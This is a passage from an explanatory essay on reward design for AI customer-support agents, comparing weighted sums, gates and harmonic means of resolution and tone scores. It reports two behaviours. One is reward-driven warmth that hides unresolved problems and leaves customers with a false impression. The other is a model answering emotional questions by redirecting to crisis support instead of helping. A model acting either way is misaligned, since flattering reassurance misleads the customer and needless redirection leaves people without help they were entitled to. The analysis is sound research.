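| Resolved, plain | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Unresolved, warm | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Unresolved, plain | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems a warm agent must solve to tie with a plain one that solves 60% | 15% | 47% | 53% | 57% |

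All three rank agents far better than satisfaction alone. However, the weighted sum still rewards warmth more when the agent fails, adding 0.15 compared with 0.05 when it succeeds. With β at 0.1, training on the weighted sum would multiply the odds of a warm reply by about 1.6 in solved cases and 4.5 in unsolved ones. The gate would multiply them by 2.7 in solved cases and leave them unchanged in unsolved ones.

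Changing the weights does not remove this pattern. With 90% of the weight on resolution, the warm agent must solve 58% of problems to tie, which is slightly better than with the gate. But warmth adds only 0.01 in solved cases and still adds 0.03 in unsolved ones. A weighted sum can make tone harmless only by nearly eliminating its reward in every case, whereas a gate can still reward tone where customers have no reason to regret it.

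Meta's experience with the Love score shows why the helpfulness and Love scores must apply to the same reply. Han and colleagues trained on helpfulness, safety and Love as separate tasks, each with its own prompts. The helpfulness model never scored replies to the Love prompts, so it could not penalize an early goodbye. The helpfulness constraint they suggest should prevent this, because they expect the helpfulness model to penalize a string of goodbyes but not a single one when the user is ready to leave. Meta's training sampled four replies to each prompt and learned from the best one, so it could apply the constraint by discarding replies below a helpfulness threshold and choosing among the rest by Love score. The threshold would have to apply to each reply and not to the average, or a policy could offset charming but unhelpful replies in one chat with extra help in another.

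Nobody has published a test of this suggestion. Its weakness is that the helpfulness score is also learned and may favour warmth too. A support team would do better to base the gate on a record of the outcome.

Gates also have drawbacks. If every sampled reply to a hard problem fails, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. More seriously, a gate that opens only when customers get what they asked for doesn't reward an agent for treating someone decently when it has to refuse them. The gate should therefore also open for a justified refusal, as the refund rubric allows, or an honest report that the money hasn't arrived yet.

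PERM uses a softer kind of gate. It combines its three empathy scores with a harmonic mean,

r = 3 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃),

which stays low if any one of them is low. Good wording therefore can't make up for misreading what the user feels. PERM then subtracts up to 0.5 for poor overall quality, such as repetition, inaccuracy or flattery. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed this penalty, the trained model's warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5 and its overall score from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100. That is a small example of warmth growing at the expense of substance when nothing else restrains it, although one language model's judgement supplied the reward and another's the test. The conversations were about everyday feelings, and none of the three averaged scores checks whether a problem was solved.

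A support team could take the harmonic mean of a resolution score and a tone score instead. Suppose a judge gives 1 for a solved problem and 0.1 for an unsolved one, and 1 for a warm reply and 0.5 for a plain one. A warm success scores 1.00, a plain success 0.67, a warm failure 0.18 and a plain failure 0.17. Warmth now adds almost nothing to a failure. But the formula treats its two inputs alike, so a curt success with a tone score of 0.1 would also score 0.18, the same as a warm failure. For most support problems, the curt success should score higher, since a customer who wants a refund would rather get it with a curt reply than be refused kindly.

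### How much of the tone effect counts as value

These designs differ mainly in how they treat the unresolved row, where warmth raises the chance of a top rating from 20% to 50%. Some of those customers were glad to be treated well on a bad day, which is part of the service. Others probably gave a good rating because the agent's manner convinced them that the problem was being handled, and they will discover later that it wasn't.

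A company that ran the random trial of warm and plain agents described earlier could estimate how much of the effect of warmth lasts by asking for a second rating a week later, when customers know whether the refund arrived. Suppose, in the invented example, that the share of top ratings among unresolved cases falls from 50% to 25% for warm replies and stays at 20% for plain ones. Then five points of the original 30-point gap remain once customers know the outcome, and the other 25 came from a false impression. The Uber experiment is partly similar, because its riders already knew how late they had been when Uber apologised.

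Even then, someone has to choose how much reward to give for the five points. The operator writes the reward, but it shouldn't be the sole judge of unresolved cases, where its interests differ from the customer's. A customer who leaves content without a refund costs the operator less than one who keeps asking. In resolved cases, their interests are much the same. It therefore makes sense to let the operator set the bonus for tone after a success, and to let customers' later ratings limit the bonus after a failure.

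Whether tone belongs in the reward also depends on the call. When a company charges a customer twice, the customer wants a refund, an explanation and a single apology. Reassurance before the refund clears may do harm if it stops the customer from checking that the money arrived. A capped bonus for tone, applied after the problem is resolved, fits this case well.

A woman who calls to close her late father's account also wants a result: the account closed, the payments stopped and no more letters in his name. But she may remember a brisk or cheerful agent long after the paperwork is done. If the agent has to ask for a death certificate before it can act, how it asks matters even though nothing is resolved yet. Any comfort she takes from the way it asks doesn't depend on a false belief about the outcome, so a later rating is less likely to reverse it. Tone should therefore count here whether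 or not the account closes that day, and it helps that a harmonic mean limits how far a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on the other. The tone score must measure how well the tone suits the situation, not how much sentiment the reply contains, because a reply full of exclamation marks would be the worst one to send her.

Training one agent to handle both calls may be difficult. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tried a prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones. With this prompt, the model's factual recall was slightly above the baseline, at 0.746 against 0.732, but its score on counselling questions fell from 3.67 to 3.35 out of 5. They think the model took an instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth too far. Models also make the opposite error. When the researchers added an emotional sentence to medical questions, an untuned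 Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. An agent that made this mistake on the bereavement call would offer the woman a helpline and leave her father's account open.
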